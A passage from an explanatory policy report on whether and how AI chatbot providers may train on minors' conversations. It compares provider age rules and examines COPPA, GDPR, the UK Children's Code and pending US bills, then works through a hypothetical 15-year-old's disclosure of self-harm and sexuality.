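| Google (Gemini) | From 13; younger children through a parent's Family Link account | Teenagers: only if they opt in | Parents can turn off access for under-13s; the chatbot may not act as a companion to minors |
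| Meta (Meta AI) | From 13 | Probably on by default | Parents can block AI characters and see which topics a teenager discusses |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Teenagers allowed | Off for signed-in users under 18 | Not established |
| Anthropic (Claude) | None; users must be 18 | No separate rule, since minors are banned | No age verification at sign-up (May 2025) |
| Amazon (Nova) | Unclear | Unclear | Not established |
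| Character.AI | Allowed, but without open-ended chat since 2025 | Not established | Runs minors' accounts on a separate, more restricted model |

These rules protect only users the provider identifies as minors. Microsoft's exclusion does not help a teenager who is signed out or who gave a false birth date. Anthropic bans minors, but if a 15-year-old claims to be an adult and the company doesn't notice, it may train on her chats as it would on an adult's.

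The safeguards in the last column also mostly concern what a chatbot may write, so a provider can give a teenager gentler replies and still train on her messages.

### Estimating a user's age

A provider can ask for a birth date, check an identity document or estimate a person's age from how they use the service. OpenAI estimates age from use. When it rolled out its system in January 2026, it listed signals such as how long an account had existed and the times of day when the person was active. Software can measure these signals without reading any messages, but they are weak evidence because many adults are also inactive during school hours.

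The conversation itself often contains better evidence of a user's age, such as a complaint about a maths teacher. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its classifiers flag conversations in which users say they are under 18, and that it was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs. Such software has to examine adults' messages too to find minors. Building it also requires examples of how minors write, so a provider that wants to exclude minors' chats from training might train a classifier on some teenagers' chats.

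Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software correctly flags 90 of them as minors but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. A third of the flagged users would then be adults. If they had to upload an identity document to get the full service back, the provider would hold proof of their legal names alongside what they had confided.

These mistakes matter much less for training. The provider could exclude all 135 flagged users from its training data without asking anyone for a document, because it loses little by leaving out the 45 adults among them. It would still train on the chats of the 10 minors it missed, unless they had opted out.

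### Children under 13 in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires the commercial services it covers to notify parents and get verifiable consent from one of them before collecting personal information from a child under 13, with limited exceptions. According to FTC staff guidance, this applies even to information that a child volunteers, including what she writes about her parents and friends. The law does not apply to what parents write about their children, so it does not cover the new mother's messages about her baby.

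COPPA covers any commercial service "directed to children", even if its terms of service ban children. To decide whether a service meets that description, the FTC considers it as a whole, including its subject matter, cartoon characters, music, advertising and actual audience. A service is not "directed to children" merely because it is suitable for them. ChatGPT would probably count as a general-audience service, while an app that offers chats with cartoon animals might not.

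If a service is directed to children but mainly aimed at older users, the company may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask neutrally, so it can't use a form that is preset to an adult's birth year.

COPPA covers a general-audience service only when the company has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. The company doesn't have to ask users' ages, and if it asks neutrally, it can rely on a false answer until it learns the truth, for example from a parent. It may also have actual knowledge if a child states her age in a post and the company monitors posts or a responsible employee sees the post.

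The staff guidance, which does not bind the Commission, gives blogs and forums as its example. Chatbots are harder to classify because software processes every message. If a reviewer grading ChatGPT's replies reads "I'm in fourth grade", OpenAI would struggle to deny that it knows the user is a child. If only a safety classifier has processed the sentence, the answer is less clear. A company that examines its users less closely may therefore have fewer obligations to them under COPPA.

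### What the amended COPPA rule says about AI training

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the regulations under COPPA, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by April 22, 2026. A company now needs a parent's separate consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC specified that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral.

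A parent can let a child use a companion app but refuse to let the app share the child's chats with another company for AI training. The app must not block the child because the parent refused, and it must not trick the parent into agreeing.

The requirement for separate consent does not cover a provider that trains its own models. The provider still needs a parent's consent to collect and use the chats, but it can include training in the same request that covers the child's access to the service. It may also be able to send chats to contractors without separate consent, because the rule does not count companies that support a service's internal operations as third parties. It is debatable whether grading replies for future training counts as supporting internal operations.

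COPPA indirectly limits a provider's own training on children's data. A company may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, and the amended rule forbids keeping it indefinitely. The FTC had already enforced the older version of this limit against Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant. According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, partly to improve its speech recognition, and failed to delete transcripts when parents asked.

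In 2022, the FTC also settled with the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app for children had collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent. The company had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. As of 2025, King and colleagues knew of no FTC action against a major language model developer for privacy violations.

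When the FTC revised its COPPA rule, it considered restricting push notifications and other techniques that keep children online. It dropped the proposal, partly because of free speech objections and partly because the restriction might have conflicted with the COPPA statute. The amended rule therefore does little to stop a chatbot from asking a child to keep talking.

### The gap between 13 and 17

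COPPA stops applying when a child turns 13. After that, American teenagers mostly have the same privacy protections as adults. California requires companies to get opt-in consent before selling or sharing the data of anyone under 16, but this does not restrict companies from training their own models on it.

European law protects teenagers for longer. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, if an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent to use her data, a parent must give or authorize that consent if she is under 16. Countries can lower the age to as low as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, chose 13.

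Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent. A provider that relies on legitimate interests to train on chats doesn't have to ask the child or the parent. It must still weigh its interests against the user's, which may override them, particularly when the user is a child. Training on a teenager's chats is therefore harder to justify than training on an adult's, and stricter rules apply to data about health and sexuality.

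The UK's Children's Code addresses training more directly, although it was written before ChatGPT and does not mention chatbots. It covers most online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those meant for adults. Services should set privacy to "high" by default and collect only the data they need for the parts of the service that a child is actively and knowingly using. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for advice is not knowingly helping to build the next model, so training on her chats by default seems very difficult to reconcile with this standard. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but the UK regulator and courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law.

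Besides its protocol for suicidal users, California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep sexually explicit content from minors. The law does not restrict training on what minors write.

Several state proposals followed SB 243. According to JCOTS, most share provisions such as disclosures, crisis protocols, safety reports and limits on sexual content and manipulative design for minors. None of these common provisions restricts training data. A Virginia bill, HB 635, would have banned companion chatbots from training on a minor's messages without a parent's written consent, but the legislature sent it for study instead of passing it. JCOTS now recommends turning training off by default on minors' accounts for all chatbots, not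 just companions.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Effect on a provider's own training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Under-13s | Needs parental consent, but not a separate one | In force |
| GDPR, Article 8 | Children below 13 to 16, depending on the country | Needs parental consent if the provider relies on consent | In force |
| UK Children's Code | Under-18s | Hard to justify by default | In force |
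| California SB 243 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for known minors | None | In force |
| Virginia HB 635 | Under-18s using companion chatbots | Would need a parent's written consent | Not passed |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (US Senate) | Minors | Would ban it | Introduced |

### Investigations, lawsuits and federal bills

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they assess and limit the effects of companion chatbots on minors. It also asked how they comply with privacy rules and what they do with personal information from conversations. The inquiry is a study, not a case against any of the companies, and the FTC does not appear to have published its findings. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the agency had also demanded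 documents from both companies after recent safety incidents.

State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads people to believe it has clinical expertise. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. If the states win, teenagers may get safer replies, but OpenAI would not necessarily have to stop training on their chats. Kentucky's suit over Character.AI's use of minors' emotional disclosures is more relevant to training.

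Of the bills in Congress, the Youth AI Privacy Act would change training the most. It would bar companies that offer chatbots from training their algorithms on minors' personal data or using that data to profile them. The bill had only been introduced when the Congressional Research Service described it in August 2026.

Two other bills have advanced further. The House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act, which would ban targeted advertising based on minors' data and require platforms to give minors the strictest privacy settings by default. Whether those settings would turn off training on minors' conversations depends on how regulators and courts interpret the requirement. A Senate committee has approved the GUARD Act, which would require age verification for AI companions and ban minors from using them.

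The committee's version of the GUARD Act defines companions broadly. A chatbot can qualify if it simulates an emotional interaction by responding to "emotional disclosures from the user", which could describe many conversations with ChatGPT. The ban would keep teenagers' intimate conversations out of training data by preventing teenagers from having them with companion chatbots, at least in products that enforce it. None of these bills had become law by August, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

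### A 15-year-old's conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old types this to a general-purpose chatbot: *I've started hurting myself again. I think I'm gay, and my dad would throw me out if he knew.*

If she lives in the United States, no federal law requires anyone's consent before a company trains a model on her message. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but that permission covers the whole account, and her father may have given it when she wanted help with chemistry. King and colleagues argue that children cannot legally consent to training. In much of the United States, she could probably cancel the contract because she is a minor, but that would not remove her message from a model already trained on it.

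In Europe, the rules depend on which country she lives in. If the provider relied on consent, she could give it herself in France or the UK, but one of her parents would have to give it in Germany. Because her message also concerns her health and sexual orientation, the provider would probably need explicit consent to train on it.

Good consent is specific, but asking her father for specific consent would tell him what she had written. A general request at sign-up would keep that private, but he wouldn't understand what he was agreeing to. He might also agree for reasons unrelated to her interests. Virginia's proposed requirement of written parental consent would have had the same weakness.

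What the provider may keep also varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, it can mostly keep whatever its terms and state law allow, and its safety software may mark the conversation for longer storage. In Europe, it needs a reason for each use. It can easily justify keeping the chat so that she can return to it. It can also easily justify keeping a short record that the chatbot showed her a crisis line, provided it has a legal basis for handling her health data. Keeping her words for years to train a model is much harder to justify, and the UK's Children's Code firmly discourages doing so by default.

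Her father has no right under COPPA to see the conversation, because she is over 12. If she were 12 and the provider knew it, he would have a right to review the personal information it had collected from her. The FTC guidance requires the company to check that he is her parent, but it does not mention an exception for a child who might be in danger if a parent read the conversation. The guidance does allow a company that has already deleted the data to answer that it has nothing to show, so deleting conversations quickly can protect a child from her parents as well as from hackers.

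Under the GDPR, the right to see the data belongs to the child. The UK regulator advises companies to respond to the child herself if she is mature enough to understand her rights, unless she authorizes a parent to act for her or it is clearly in her best interests for a parent to do so. A provider should probably refuse her father's request, given what she wrote about him.

A teenager who tells a chatbot that she is gay is more likely to lose her secret through a parental control than through a legal request. Meta lets parents see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI, and a label such as "sexuality" could expose her. OpenAI has said that parents cannot read a linked teenager's chats but may receive an alert about serious danger, with only the information they need to keep her safe. This design is better because OpenAI can alert her parents to self-harm without telling them that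 she is gay. But her father might ask why she is hurting herself, or take her phone and read the conversation.

A parent who finds out about self-harm in time may save a child's life, so complete secrecy would be a mistake too. A provider could let a teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts. The provider would still need a plan for emergencies when that adult does not answer.

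Training involves no such emergency, so the provider can leave her conversation out without putting her at risk that night. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban training on minors' chats, so nobody would have to ask her father. But developers would lose examples of how teenagers describe self-harm, which could make future chatbots worse at recognizing it. Older teenagers and young adults could donate some conversations for this purpose, with clinicians deciding how to use them, though few 13-year-olds would be represented.

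A ban would also require the provider to work out that she is 15, but her message contains few clues and could have come from a 20-year-old who still lives at home. The provider could avoid this problem by excluding conversations about self-harm and sexuality from training for users of all ages, since both subjects are much easier to detect in her message than her age.
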